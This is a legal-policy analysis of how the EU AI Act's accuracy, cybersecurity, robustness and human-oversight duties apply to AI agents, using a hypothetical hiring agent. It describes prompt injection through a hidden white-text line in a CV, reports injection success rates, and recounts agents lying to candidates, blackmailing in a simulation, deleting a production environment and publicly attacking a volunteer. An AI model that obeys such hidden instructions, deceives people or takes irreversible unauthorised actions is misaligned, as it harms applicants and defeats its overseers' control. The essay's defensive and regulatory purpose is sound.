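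The freedom has limits, since an authority could object that a per-step figure is not a "relevant" metric for a product that fills vacancies. AESIA tells providers to choose metrics that follow from the intended purpose and help reduce the risks they have identified, so a hiring agent's metrics should reveal wrongly rejected applicants. The appropriate level should also depend on how much the agent does alone. Rabanser and colleagues argue that an agent that succeeds at 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably at the rest may be a useful assistant if a person checks its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

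A provider that declares 99% accuracy per step is still subject to Article 15, but it can comply on paper with a true figure that doesn't show how often qualified applicants lose their chance. This leaves applicants in much the same position as if the provider had escaped the article. An authority that objects must rely on the words "relevant" and "appropriate" and on the non-binding preamble. Its case would be much easier to make if a technical standard specified how to choose the metric.

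### The standards on accuracy

In its 2024 policy brief *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) says it may not be possible for such a standard to prescribe metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The JRC says the main aim should be general requirements that make providers show their chosen metrics and thresholds are "demonstrably appropriate and effective". Such a rule would suit agents, because it would let providers choose a metric but make them justify the choice.

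European standards bodies have started on this standard but have changed where it sits in their programme. Late in 2025 it was part of the draft prEN 18229-2, which AESIA expected to become the basis for evaluating accuracy and robustness. ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute, gives that draft's title as "Accuracy and robustness" and the end of its comment period as 6 January 2026. By July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, listed prEN 18229-2 as "Transparency" and included no separate part on accuracy. Accuracy now has its own Part 4, which began on 4 August 2026 according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a German project listing, so the committee seems to have split the old draft.

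The published description of Part 4, in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, is short and doesn't mention agents. It describes a document with terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance on accuracy for organisations that market AI systems in any sector. A related draft on logging, in iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*, repeats the Act's broad definition of performance, but it lists "changes in accuracy of AI predictions" among the events worth recording, which suggests that the drafters still have classifiers partly in mind.

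There is also little time to finish the accuracy standard. The logging draft went out for formal comment in May 2026, and iTeh Standards lists its expected publication as May 2027. If the accuracy standard also takes a year, it must go out for comment around the end of 2026 to appear before the high-risk duties begin on 2 December 2027.

The international standard closest to the subject is ISO/IEC 4213. According to the IEC (2022), its 2022 version covers only how to measure "classification performance". A replacement is now out for comment among national standards bodies, and ISO describes its scope as classification, regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation. Portail Qualité also lists ISO/IEC 23282, a standard in development on evaluating language software. It might help with an agent's emails, but no title on the list refers to agents. The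 office agent's provider could use the new ISO/IEC 4213 to measure the shortlist, but not to establish whether the agent handled the whole vacancy well.

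## Adversarial example: whether the term covers instructions hidden in what an agent reads

An agent that scores well on honest applications may still fail when an applicant tries to cheat. One of the 200 warehouse applicants could add a line to their CV, in white text on a white background, telling any AI that reads the file to rank that applicant first. The manager would not see the line, but the office agent would read it with the rest of the CV and might obey it. This is prompt injection, in which instructions placed in material a model reads lead the model to do something its user or operator did not want.

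Article 15(5) of the AI Act names several kinds of attack on high-risk systems, including adversarial examples but not prompt injection. The table gives the full paragraph from the European Commission's online text.

| Wording, in order | The office agent |
|---|---|
| "High-risk AI systems shall be resilient against attempts by unauthorised third parties" | This is a general duty, and it applies if the applicant is such a party. |
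| "to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting system vulnerabilities" | A changed ranking is a changed output. |
| "The technical solutions aiming to ensure the cybersecurity of high-risk AI systems" | The provider has to build something and cannot rely on staff rules alone. |
| "shall be appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks" | An agent that can send emails needs more protection than one that only reads them. |
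| "The technical solutions to address AI specific vulnerabilities shall include, where appropriate," | A list follows, and the word "include" leaves it open. |
| "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks" | The provider has five tasks, and prevention is only the first. |
| "trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)" | The applicant does not touch the training data. |
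| "or pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning)," | Nor does the applicant touch the model. |
| "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" | The hidden line may be such an input. |
| "(adversarial examples or model evasion)," | These are technical names for the inputs in the row above. |
| "confidentiality attacks or model flaws" | A hidden line that asks for the other applicants' data might be a confidentiality attack. |

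### A term from image recognition

In 2013, Szegedy and co-authors showed that they could make an image classifier give the wrong label by changing a picture so slightly that people saw no difference. They called the altered pictures adversarial examples. In mathematical terms, a classifier *f* gives a label to a picture *x*, whose correct label is *y*. The attacker looks for a change *d* such that

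*f*(*x* + *d*) ≠ *y*, where no part of *d* is larger than a bound *e*.

Goodfellow and co-authors found a quick way to do this in 2014. For each pixel, the attacker calculates whether raising or lowering its value would increase the model's error, then shifts the value by *e* in that direction. In their best-known example, a model classified a picture as a panda with 58% confidence. After a change with *e* = 0.007, too small to see, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence. In *Threats and vulnerabilities in artificial intelligence and agentic AI models*, Radanliev, Santos and Maple repeated the method with bounds of 0.01, 0.1 and 0.15 and confirmed that a larger bound produces more errors.

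The bound also keeps the correct label the same. A picture of a panda still shows a panda after a tiny change, so the tester knows that any label other than *y* is an error.

Prompt injection has no limit on the size of the change *e*. A job applicant can add one line or three pages to a CV. The owner of a website that the agent visits writes the entire text, so there is no original input *x* to compare it with. Text also has no natural measure of smallness, since adding the word "not" can reverse a sentence. Without a small *e*, the tester cannot assume that the correct output *y* stays the same. An applicant who adds a forklift licence to a CV ought to move up the list, so a changed ranking does not prove an attack. If the task is to fill the vacancy, there is no single correct *y* even before the text is changed.

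A tester can still define a successful injection by asking who had the authority to give the instruction. If the agent forwards the other applicants' files because of an instruction in a CV, it has done something the manager never authorised. For rankings, the tester can run the agent many times with and without the hidden line. The injection has worked if the line improves the applicant's average place but contains no information about their abilities.

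Radanliev and colleagues also consider the usual definition too narrow for agents, because it covers changes to a static model's input, while an agent's behaviour develops through feedback. They divide an agent into layers for perceiving, reasoning and acting, and argue that an attack on the perceiving layer can spread to the other two. They ran experiments only on image classifiers, so the paper offers more a framework than evidence about agents. They also found much less research on agents: their search of one large database of academic papers returned 973 records on adversarial attacks on AI and 101 on such attacks on agentic AI.

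### One application, tested word by word

The hidden line is clearly an input. *prEN 18282*, CEN-CENELEC's draft standard on AI cybersecurity, repeats the Act's definition of "input data", which covers data "provided to or directly acquired by" a system. Applicants provide their CVs, and the agent acquires a web page when it looks up a former employer, so the definition covers both.

The applicant also designed the line to influence the agent, since it has no other use. Other cases are less clear. An applicant who fills a CV with keywords from the job advertisement wants to impress any reader, human or machine. A copywriter's portfolio may contain a sample email asking the reader to reply at once, and the agent may mistake this for an instruction, though nobody designed it to mislead an AI. Nolte and colleagues assign accidental causes like this to the robustness duty in Article 15(4) and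 deliberate ones to Article 15(5).

The hardest question is whether the model made a mistake. A provider could argue that it did not, because developers train language models to follow instructions and this one followed an instruction. But the same defence would apply to a classifier that labels an altered image of a panda "gibbon", since it too has applied exactly what it learned in training. Nolte and colleagues observe that the attacks on the Act's list exploit "default properties of a properly functioning ML model", not coding errors. If a model that works as trained could not make a mistake, no adversarial example would meet the definition.

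"Mistake" therefore has to refer to the job the system is supposed to do. A hiring agent that ranks an applicant first because of a hidden instruction has done that job badly. The Act refers to inputs "designed to" cause a mistake, so the attack does not have to succeed. The instruction can count even if the applicant would have come first without it and the ranking is therefore correct.

It is less clear that the applicant is an "unauthorised third party". The employer invited applications, so in one sense the applicant had permission to send the agent a file. But permission to apply for a job does not include permission to direct the employer's software. AESIA's (2025) cybersecurity guide supports this reading. It says attackers can include legitimate users who use a system for illicit purposes and insiders who exceed their role. A job applicant is in nearly the same position as the attacker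 in one of the guide's running examples, an applicant for public aid who submits a malicious input pattern so that the software deciding on applications will grant the money.

The Act does not define the remaining term, "system vulnerability". Nolte and colleagues borrow a definition from the US catalogue of software flaws, which describes a vulnerability as a weakness that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability. A ranking that any applicant can rewrite lacks integrity. To test whether a vulnerability is specific to AI, Nolte and colleagues suggest imagining the system with its AI model replaced by software that follows human-written rules. If the vulnerability disappears, it is specific to AI. The office agent's weakness is specific to AI by this test, because a program that only read the "years of experience" field would ignore the hidden line.

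### The narrow and the broad reading

On the narrow reading, "adversarial examples" keeps its technical meaning, and the words before it in Article 15(5) only explain it. The term then covers small changes to an input that make a model misclassify it, but not hidden instructions. The drafting history gives this reading some support. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 already referred to inputs designed to cause a mistake, before the name "prompt injection" came into use in 2022. Lawmakers later added model evasion and confidentiality attacks to the list, but not prompt injection, although it was well known by then.

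On the broad reading, the ordinary words define what the law covers, and the terms in brackets are only specialists' names for it. This reading is more convincing. The words "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake" don't limit the size of the change or mention classification. Specialists don't require the change to be too small to notice, either. Radanliev and colleagues count stickers on a stop sign as an adversarial example, and AESIA mentions a patterned T-shirt that could fool an attendance camera.

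Even if the narrow reading of the outdated term "adversarial example" is correct, Article 15(5) still requires a high-risk hiring agent to be resilient against prompt injection. The article's list is open, so prompt injection is not excluded just because it isn't listed. The list also ends with "model flaws", which Nolte and colleagues call vague and interpret as flaws that let someone exploit an AI-specific vulnerability. An inability to tell the manager's instructions from an applicant's fits that description well. The article's first sentence also requires resilience against outsiders who alter a system's outputs, whatever their method is called.

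Article 15 leaves a loophole because it does not bind providers of agents outside the high-risk category. An office agent whose documentation consistently excludes use in hiring, for example, may still read thousands of emails from strangers. Nannini and colleagues note that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers standalone software, including agents that are not high-risk, and can impose cybersecurity duties on them. That act protects systems against interference but does not require that an agent cause no harm in normal operation.

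### How specialists classify hidden instructions

In 2025 the US standards agency NIST published a taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It lists adversarial examples, which make a model misclassify something, under predictive AI and prompt injection under generative AI. It also distinguishes attackers who type instructions directly from those who plant them in material the model will later read. The taxonomy has no legal force in the EU, but a provider could cite it to support the narrow reading. That would be a poor defence, because the same document shows that specialists regard hidden instructions as a standard form of attack.

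| Source | Adversarial example | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| NIST | An altered input that makes a predictive model misclassify | A separate attack on generative AI |
| CEN-CENELEC | An input with "a small perturbation" that causes very different, unwanted behaviour | A separate term, "indirect prompt injection" |
| AESIA | An input that leads the model to a wrong prediction | Not named |
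| Nolte and colleagues | A sample that an adversary modifies to change a model's output, often undetectably | Jailbreaks, a related attack, fall under cybersecurity |

CEN-CENELEC's draft matters most of the four, because a provider that follows a harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. The drafters sent it out for comment in May 2026 and expect to publish the standard in January 2027. Its definition of an adversarial example is close to the one used in image recognition, and its only illustration is noise added to a picture. Read literally, the definition covers some injections, since one white line in a two-page CV is a "small perturbation" of a typical CV. It does not cover a web page that an attacker wrote from scratch, although the agent may do the same thing after reading either.

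The draft fills that gap by separately defining indirect prompt injection as an attack in which someone embeds instructions in data to influence a system "contrary to its intended use". This wording works for an agent sold only for screening applicants. But if the provider sells the agent for "any office task", its intended use could include forwarding a folder of CVs to an outside address or putting one name at the top of a list, so hidden instructions to do either might not meet the definition. The definition would work better if it depended on whether the user had authorised the behaviour.

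Hidden instructions could also count as data poisoning under the draft, which extends that term to data a system retrieves while in use. The Act refers only to the training data set. For poisoning, adversarial attacks, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, the draft has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling the threat. The table of contents shows a single clause of about a page for threats to generative AI, without those divisions. Nannini and colleagues had warned in April that two recent surveys of attacks on agents came too late for the January working drafts.

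AESIA's December 2025 guide is the least suited to agents. Many of its protections against malicious inputs assume numbers, images or fixed categories. For example, the provider of the aid software rejects values outside the expected range. This works because applicants fill in structured fields, but a range check cannot reject a well-written English sentence. AESIA also advises against letting the public enter data directly into a model unless strictly necessary, but an agent that screens applicants has to read what the public sends. The guide does refer providers to a regularly updated list of security risks for language models, and AESIA stresses that its own catalogue of threats is not closed. A provider that applied only the guide's measures would probably have little protection against the hidden line.

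### How often hidden instructions work

Whether Article 15(5) imposes an impossible duty depends partly on how well agents resist hidden instructions. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models in 41 scenarios. The models worked as agents that called tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants had to make the agent do something harmful and keep the user from noticing. They succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Every model failed sometimes, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models, so an applicant would not need to know which model an employer's agent uses.

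Anthropic publishes rates for repeated attempts against its own models. These rates matter because an attacker can usually try again. The table combines figures from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, VentureBeat, WorkOS's *AI agent governance* (2026) and TechFeed.

| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Strong attacks selected by the security firm Gray Swan | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | The Decoder |
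| Claude Opus 4.6 | Operating a graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | The same, with safeguards | not given | 57.1% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment, no added safeguards | 0% | 0% after 200 | WorkOS |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 | TechFeed |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 | TechFeed |

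The tests differ, so only the last two rows show progress directly. Anthropic developed the newer benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes that test AI, after its models had nearly reached the best possible score on the old one. It contains 1,130 broadly applicable attacks in 28 scenarios that cover coding, tool use and graphical interfaces. The Opus 5 figures date from July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios when it ran in Anthropic's own software. Anthropic has since released newer models. Its report on Fable 5.2, which Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed in November in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also has a section on prompt injection in agents.

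Repeated attempts help the attacker, but less than they would if each attempt were independent. If each attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of success, 100 attempts would succeed at least once 99% of the time (1 − 0.953¹⁰⁰), but the actual figure was 63%. Attacks probably almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed quickly in others. A provider therefore learns more from the results for each kind of task than from the average.

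At the rate for Opus 5, if ten applicants for a warehouse job each included a hidden line, there would be about a 2% chance that at least one line works. Across a thousand such vacancies, about 20 lines would work. This is only an illustration, because none of these tests measured hiring and most applicants are less skilled than the people who design the attacks. But a fixed collection of attacks may understate what someone could achieve by adapting to a particular product.

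A good benchmark result may also hide a weakness elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 had the best result yet on an external Gray Swan benchmark. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* objected that the model and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking prompt injection, and that Anthropic reported this quietly beneath a reassuring headline. Both findings can be true if they come from different tests. A provider that chooses which result to show an authority has the same freedom as one that chooses its accuracy metric.

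### What the duty to "prevent" requires

If "prevent" means that no attack may ever succeed, no provider of a general agent can currently show that it complies. Even the perfect browser result, with no successful attacks in 129 scenarios, would not be enough. If those scenarios were a random sample of what an agent will meet, the true success rate could still be as high as about 2.3% (roughly three divided by 129, at 95% confidence). Attackers don't choose at random, so the real uncertainty is greater. The Decoder also reports that OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

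The Act does not demand complete protection. It requires "measures to prevent" attacks, but also measures to detect, respond to and resolve them, which would be pointless if prevention always worked. Nolte and colleagues give two practical reasons why the law cannot require complete protection: nobody can anticipate every type of attack, and attackers adapt to each defence. They also cite Article 9, which allows some risk to remain if it is acceptable. CEN-CENELEC's draft also offers no guarantee against all attacks. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the draft lets the provider use an alternative and justify it in the technical documentation.

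Article 15(4) requires systems to be "as resilient as possible", while the first sentence of Article 15(5) requires them to be "resilient". Nolte and colleagues think the first wording demands the utmost and the second slightly less, because a provider has less control over attackers than over its own system's faults. Leaving out "as possible" could instead make Article 15(5) stricter, but their reading fits better with its next sentence, which requires solutions "appropriate" to the risks. A system can suffer a successful attack and still be resilient if it limits the damage and recovers.

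For the office agent, the five tasks could mean the following:

- **Prevent:** software removes text that a person could not see before the model reads a CV.
- **Detect:** the agent's provider compares rankings with and without suspicious passages.
- **Respond:** the system holds back all rejections for the affected vacancy.
- **Resolve:** the provider corrects the weakness and the agent ranks the applicants again.
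- **Control:** the system limits what the agent can do even when it obeys the hidden line.

All of these measures are feasible, so the duty can be met. The acceptable level of remaining risk should depend on what a successful attack would do. A 2% success rate might be acceptable if the attack misplaces an interview slot, but not if it sends 200 people's personal data to a stranger. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* treats even a 1% success rate as a meaningful risk, based on tests with an attacker who combined several known techniques.

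### Limits outside the model

Nannini and colleagues argue that a system should enforce limits on an agent's permissions outside the generative model. If a provider only instructs the model never to forward CVs, that instruction is text competing with the text in the application, and a line hidden there can still lead the model to try to email a CV. Software outside the model can compare the recipient of each email with a list of permitted addresses and block the request if there is no match. The hidden line cannot affect this check because the software never reads it.

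WorkOS, which sells access-control software, uses the figures for Opus 4.6 to support this approach. Attacks on the model succeeded in 78.6% of cases with a graphical interface and in none in the restricted coding environment, and WorkOS attributes the difference to the actions available. That explanation is plausible, but the comparison doesn't establish it, because the two tests also differed in what the agent read and the tasks it performed. The result does show that a model's score in one setting is weak evidence of its safety in another.

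Permission limits count towards the duty in Article 15(5) because they are technical solutions that limit or contain the consequences of an attack, which is how CEN-CENELEC defines "control". They also prevent some attacks in the ordinary sense, because an agent that cannot email outsiders cannot leak the applications by email. Nannini and colleagues conclude that any standard applying the Act's cybersecurity requirement to agents with tools must address how a system manages their permissions.

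They do not satisfy the whole duty, however, because Article 15(5) protects a system's outputs as well as its use. The hidden line can put a cheating applicant first without giving the agent any new permission, because ranking applicants is already the agent's job. The provider can reduce this effect, but not eliminate it, by having the agent score each application in a separate run, so that applicants can raise their own scores but not lower anyone else's. It can also have a person compare the top ten CVs with their scores.

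A stricter method tracks where information comes from. PYMNTS reports that Microsoft has developed a system called FIDES, which uses "information flow control" to prevent indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning by fixed rules rather than the model's judgement. Such systems generally mark outside material, and anything the model produces after reading it, as untrusted. The software then refuses sensitive actions that depend on marked material. This can work well for payments or passwords. Hiring is more difficult, because every ranking and rejection depends on what applicants wrote. The provider would have to let some untrusted information through in a narrow form, such as a score from one to five, and the hidden line could still influence that score.

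AESIA already recommends the principle behind permission limits for people. It tells providers to list everyone who interacts with the system and to give each person the fewest privileges they need. Its list includes data scientists, developers and administrators, but not the AI itself. If a provider added the office agent to that list, it would have to justify the agent's access to the shared inbox, the payroll folder and the open web one by one. This is hard for an agent sold for "any office task", because a customer may need any of those permissions one day. The provider can meet this duty by granting permissions task by task, so that the agent loses access to payroll whenever it reads applications, but this makes the product slower and less convenient.

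## Robustness and human override: duties that assume an output can be stopped or reversed

Limits on an agent's permissions reduce the damage an attacker can do, but an agent can also cause harm when nobody is attacking it. The AI Act deals with this mainly through two requirements for high-risk systems. Article 15(4) requires robustness, which Nolte and colleagues read as protection against unintentional causes. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system and step in. The table gives the main wording of both articles, as published by the European Commission, and applies it to a classifier that sorts CVs.

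| Provision | Wording | A CV classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Article 15(4), robustness | "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies" | A corrupted file should not produce a confident "not qualified". |
| | "within the system or the environment in which the system operates" | The fault may lie in the employer's software. |
| | "in particular due to their interaction with natural persons or other systems" | A recruiter may upload the wrong file. |
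| | "technical redundancy solutions, which may include backup or fail-safe plans" | If the classifier fails, recruiters sort the CVs by hand. |
| Article 15(4), systems that keep learning | limit the risk of "possibly biased outputs influencing input for future operations" | A classifier that learns only from people it selected never discovers whom it wrongly rejected. |
| Article 14(4)(d), override | "not to use the high-risk AI system" | The recruiter reads the CVs unaided. |
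| | "or to otherwise disregard, override or reverse the output" | The recruiter changes "not qualified" to "qualified". |
| Article 14(4)(e), stopping | "interrupt the system through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure" | The recruiter stops the sorting halfway. |
| | "that allows the system to come to a halt in a safe state" | The unsorted CVs stay where they were. |

These duties work for a hiring classifier because a wrong label does nothing to an applicant until a recruiter acts on it. The recruiter can stop the classifier at any time without making things worse, and correcting the label before acting on it fully undoes the mistake. The drafters seem to have had such systems in mind. Article 14(4)(b), which concerns people's tendency to rely too much on a machine, singles out systems that provide "information or recommendations for decisions to be taken by natural persons". Gardhouse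 and colleagues call it naive to assume that people can follow an agent's behaviour as it happens and that halting or reversing its actions is technically feasible.

Nolte and colleagues argue that Article 15(1) sets a general principle, an "appropriate" level of robustness, and that "as resilient as possible" specifies what it requires. On this reading, the appropriate level is the highest one possible, given the system's purpose, the state of the art and the Act's other requirements.

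Machine-learning researchers often measure robustness by comparing accuracy on an ordinary test set with accuracy on an altered one. Suppose the office agent handles 74 of 100 vacancies well under normal conditions and 60 when the calendar service drops some of its requests. The 14-point drop measures how much more often the agent fails, but not what happens when it does. An agent that stops and asks for help could have the same score as one that books two people into the same slot and emails both. An agent's provider therefore needs to measure the consequences of failures as well as their number.

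### Three actions of the office agent

The table applies the duties to three things the office agent might do while filling the warehouse vacancy.

| Action | Can the manager override or reverse it? | Does stopping leave a safe state? |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting a ranking of 200 applicants | Yes, by reordering or deleting it | Yes, because no applicant has heard anything |
| Sending a rejection email | Partly, by reopening the application and apologising | Stopping prevents further emails but does nothing about this one |
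| Moving the new employee's file from the recruitment database to the payroll database | Only if the agent kept a copy or a record of its changes | Not if it has deleted the old file and not yet created the new one |

The draft ranking is an ordinary recommendation, and Article 14 suits it as well as it suits a classifier's labels.

Whether the manager can "reverse" the rejection depends on what the output is. If it is the decision to reject, the manager can reverse it while the vacancy is open, but if it is the email, the manager can't take it back once the applicant has read it, and the applicant may have taken a worse job elsewhere by the time an apology arrives. Disregarding an email that has already been sent doesn't protect the applicant either. When the output is an action like this, a provider would therefore have a poor argument if it relied on the word "or" in "disregard, override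 or reverse" to claim that the manager only needs to be able to disregard the output.

Stopping the agent halfway through the update can itself cause the harm. Within one database, programmers can usually group changes so that either all of them take effect or none does. Two databases from different companies often have no shared mechanism for this, so if the agent is stopped after deleting the employee's file from one and before creating it in the other, neither will have the file. Emails the agent has already scheduled on the company's mail server will also still go out unless the stopping procedure cancels them.

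Gardhouse and colleagues likewise argue that "rollbacks", which return a system to an earlier state, need a clearly defined safe state, and that an agent that takes irreversible actions may not have one. They add that a kill switch works only if someone can specify in advance what should trigger it. This is true of an automatic switch, but a person can press a stop button for an unforeseen reason if they notice the problem in time.

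*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) reports that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a live production environment in December 2025, causing a 13-hour regional outage of Amazon's cloud service. Stopping an agent after such a deletion achieves little. A copy of whatever it deleted would help more, so the "backup" plans in Article 15(4) are more useful here than the stop button in Article 14.

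Speed makes even reversible actions hard to supervise. At one email a second, the office agent sends 190 rejections in just over three minutes. A manager who spends two minutes on each application would need more than six hours to check them all. If the manager instead watches the emails go out and notices a mistake after 30 seconds, the agent will already have sent 30 rejections.

### Whether the override duty is impossible

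Article 14(4) requires providers to enable human intervention only "as appropriate and proportionate", with measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". Without these qualifications, it would require providers to make even a sent email reversible, which no provider can do. The duty still applies to agents, and because more autonomy calls for more oversight, a provider cannot cite its agent's independence as a reason for offering less.

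The words "when technically feasible" apply only to measures that the provider builds into the system. The provider may also, or instead, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, but Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act does little to make deployers do so. Deployers must appoint competent people, follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend it when certain risks arise. In the paper's view, these duties do not clearly oblige deployers to set up complex oversight arrangements. An instruction to approve every rejection before it goes out is simple enough to bind the employer, but an instruction to build a monitoring system for the agent's database changes may not be. A provider could then formally satisfy Article 14 by specifying a safeguard that no one installs.

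Gardhouse and Oueslati also object that Article 14 treats oversight mainly as a matter of human attention, although controlling agents depends on technical infrastructure such as anomaly detection and automatic logging. The objection is partly right. Article 14(4)(a) mentions detecting anomalies, and the Act separately requires automatic record-keeping, but neither rule requires the provider to install software that blocks a harmful action before a person sees it. *Recital 73* in the Act's preamble (artificialintelligenceact.eu) goes further, stating that oversight measures should, where appropriate, guarantee "in-built operational constraints that cannot be overridden by the system itself".

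### Harm when nothing is broken

Suppose the manager tells the office agent to fill the vacancy by Friday at the lowest reasonable wage. The agent falsely tells each of three finalists that the other two have offered to work for less. One of them believes it and accepts a low wage, so the agent fills the vacancy on time. The email software, the calendar and the model have all worked as built, but the agent has used unacceptable means, as Claude did when it resorted to blackmail in Anthropic's simulated company.

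The measures named in Article 15(4) would not help. A backup copy of the same model would probably produce the same lie. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the safeguards the article suggests in practice: backup systems for failed components, blocks on outputs when the system's confidence is low, and shutdowns when predefined errors occur. None of these would activate here, because no component has failed and the agent's confidence in its plan may be high. Gardhouse and colleagues conclude that unintended ways of pursuing a goal remain "largely out of scope", along with changes in an agent's objectives and harms that build up over long interactions.

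The preamble supports a reasonable counterargument. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 75* describes robustness as resilience to "harmful or otherwise undesirable behaviour" resulting from limitations in the system or its environment, and suggests that a system should be able to interrupt itself safely when it operates "outside certain predetermined boundaries". A model's willingness to lie is arguably such a limitation, and a provider could set a boundary against discussing other candidates' wages. One could also call the lie an "error", since an agent that deceives applicants has done its job badly.

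This reading is possible but strained. The recital's examples are errors, faults, inconsistencies and unexpected situations, and Article 15(4) puts "errors" beside "faults" and then turns to redundancy. The broader reading also works only for boundaries that someone thought to set. Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that Article 15(4) might cover failures that arise between several agents, and mention pricing software at German petrol stations that learned to collude and raised margins. It is hard to identify an error or fault in that case, because the stations presumably wanted the software to raise margins.

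The rule on feedback loops is also narrow, covering only biased outputs in systems that "continue to learn". Nolte and colleagues understand this as online learning, in which a model keeps updating its parameters. The office agent's model may stay fixed while its saved notes change, so a provider could argue that the rule does not apply. However, such notes fit Recital 128's description of learning. An agent can also have a feedback loop within a single task. If it misreads a CV and records "no forklift licence" in the applicant database, it may later read its own note as a fact. The general duty about errors covers that note even if the rule on learning systems does not. Nolte and colleagues add that feedback can also make a fixed model less accurate by changing the data it receives, so Article 15(1) may require the provider to address it anyway.

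### How far risk management fills the gap

Article 9 does not depend on a fault. Under the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must run a risk management system throughout the life of a high-risk AI system. The provider has to:

- identify and analyse "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights when people use the system as intended
- estimate and evaluate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse
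- evaluate other risks that emerge from monitoring the system after sale
- adopt measures against the risks it has identified

The provider must first eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible", then control those it cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. The risk that remains must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall.

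The lie about wages comes under Article 9 only if it poses the right kind of risk. The logging draft, prEN 18229-1, takes its definition of harm from the draft risk management standard, prEN 18228, and limits it to damage to health or interference with fundamental rights. Damage to property counts only when it can lead to one of these, so Article 9 doesn't cover an agent that only wastes the employer's money. It clearly covers an agent that lies about wages mainly to applicants with foreign names, because discrimination interferes with a fundamental right. If the agent tells everyone the same lie, the case is borderline.

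The risk must also be known or reasonably foreseeable. Providers can hardly call coercion or deception by agents unforeseeable now that researchers have published examples. Gardhouse and Oueslati describe one from outside the laboratory. In February 2026, after a volunteer rejected an agent's contribution to a software project, the agent, using OpenClaw software, wrote and published an article attacking the volunteer. A provider may still fail to foresee the particular form such behaviour takes when an agent handles applications for a warehouse job. Monitoring after sale helps because a risk discovered at one customer becomes a known risk for all the others, but it doesn't protect the first applicant affected.

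Article 9(3) limits Article 9 to risks that "may be reasonably mitigated or eliminated" through design, development or technical information. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, this limit may leave out unexpected harms. Taken to its extreme, it would reward a provider whose agent is beyond control, because a risk that no design can reduce would fall outside the article.

That reading goes too far. The test in Article 9(3) is whether the provider can reasonably reduce a risk, and it can do that without predicting every form the behaviour will take. Agents take nearly all harmful actions through tools, and the provider can remove a tool, restrict it or require approval for its use. For example, the provider could let the office agent send only prewritten messages about wages, which would reduce the risk of this lie and many others. Under the European Commission's *Recital 65*, risk management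 also includes "possible risks arising from the interaction between the AI system and the environment". The limit more plausibly excludes matters such as an employer's own decision to pay badly. The dispute will be over "reasonably", because a provider may argue that a restriction is unreasonable if it removes the product's main selling point.

Testing has a similar weakness, because the provider has to think of a failure before it can define a metric for it. The provider must test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds". It could, for example, require that the agent make a false statement to a candidate in fewer than one in 1,000 simulated vacancies. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 3,000 runs with no false statements, which is practical for software. But this metric would not show whether the agent had started reading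 candidates' private messages.

### Meeting the duties by design

Providers can make agents comply with Article 14 because they decide when an action becomes final. A provider can have the agent prepare every rejection as a draft and send nothing until the manager approves. The email is then a recommendation, which the manager can disregard or change as easily as a classifier's label. Article 14 depends on that ability to override, so it works well for such an agent.

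Not every action needs approval if the provider spreads the actions out. The agent could hold each email for an hour so that pressing stop in that time cancels it, or send ten rejections and wait for the manager to look at them before sending the other 180. For the move between databases, the agent should create the payroll record first, check it, and delete the old file last, so that an interruption would leave two copies instead of none.

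When an agent cannot undo an action, it may be able to offset it with a further step, called a compensating action. After mistakenly rejecting a job applicant, for example, it could reopen the application, tell the applicant and hold an interview slot. This only works if the agent has recorded whom it rejected and why, and if the vacancy is still open. A compensating action does not fully satisfy a duty to "reverse" an output, but it is probably what "appropriate and proportionate" requires for a rejection email.

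A spending limit caps a loss even if nobody foresaw its cause. If the office agent may spend €500 a day on job advertisements and the manager checks the account once a week, the agent can waste at most €3,500 before someone notices. Similarly, limiting an agent to 20 rejections a day reduces the number of people a bad ranking can hurt, although it doesn't protect the first 20 each day.

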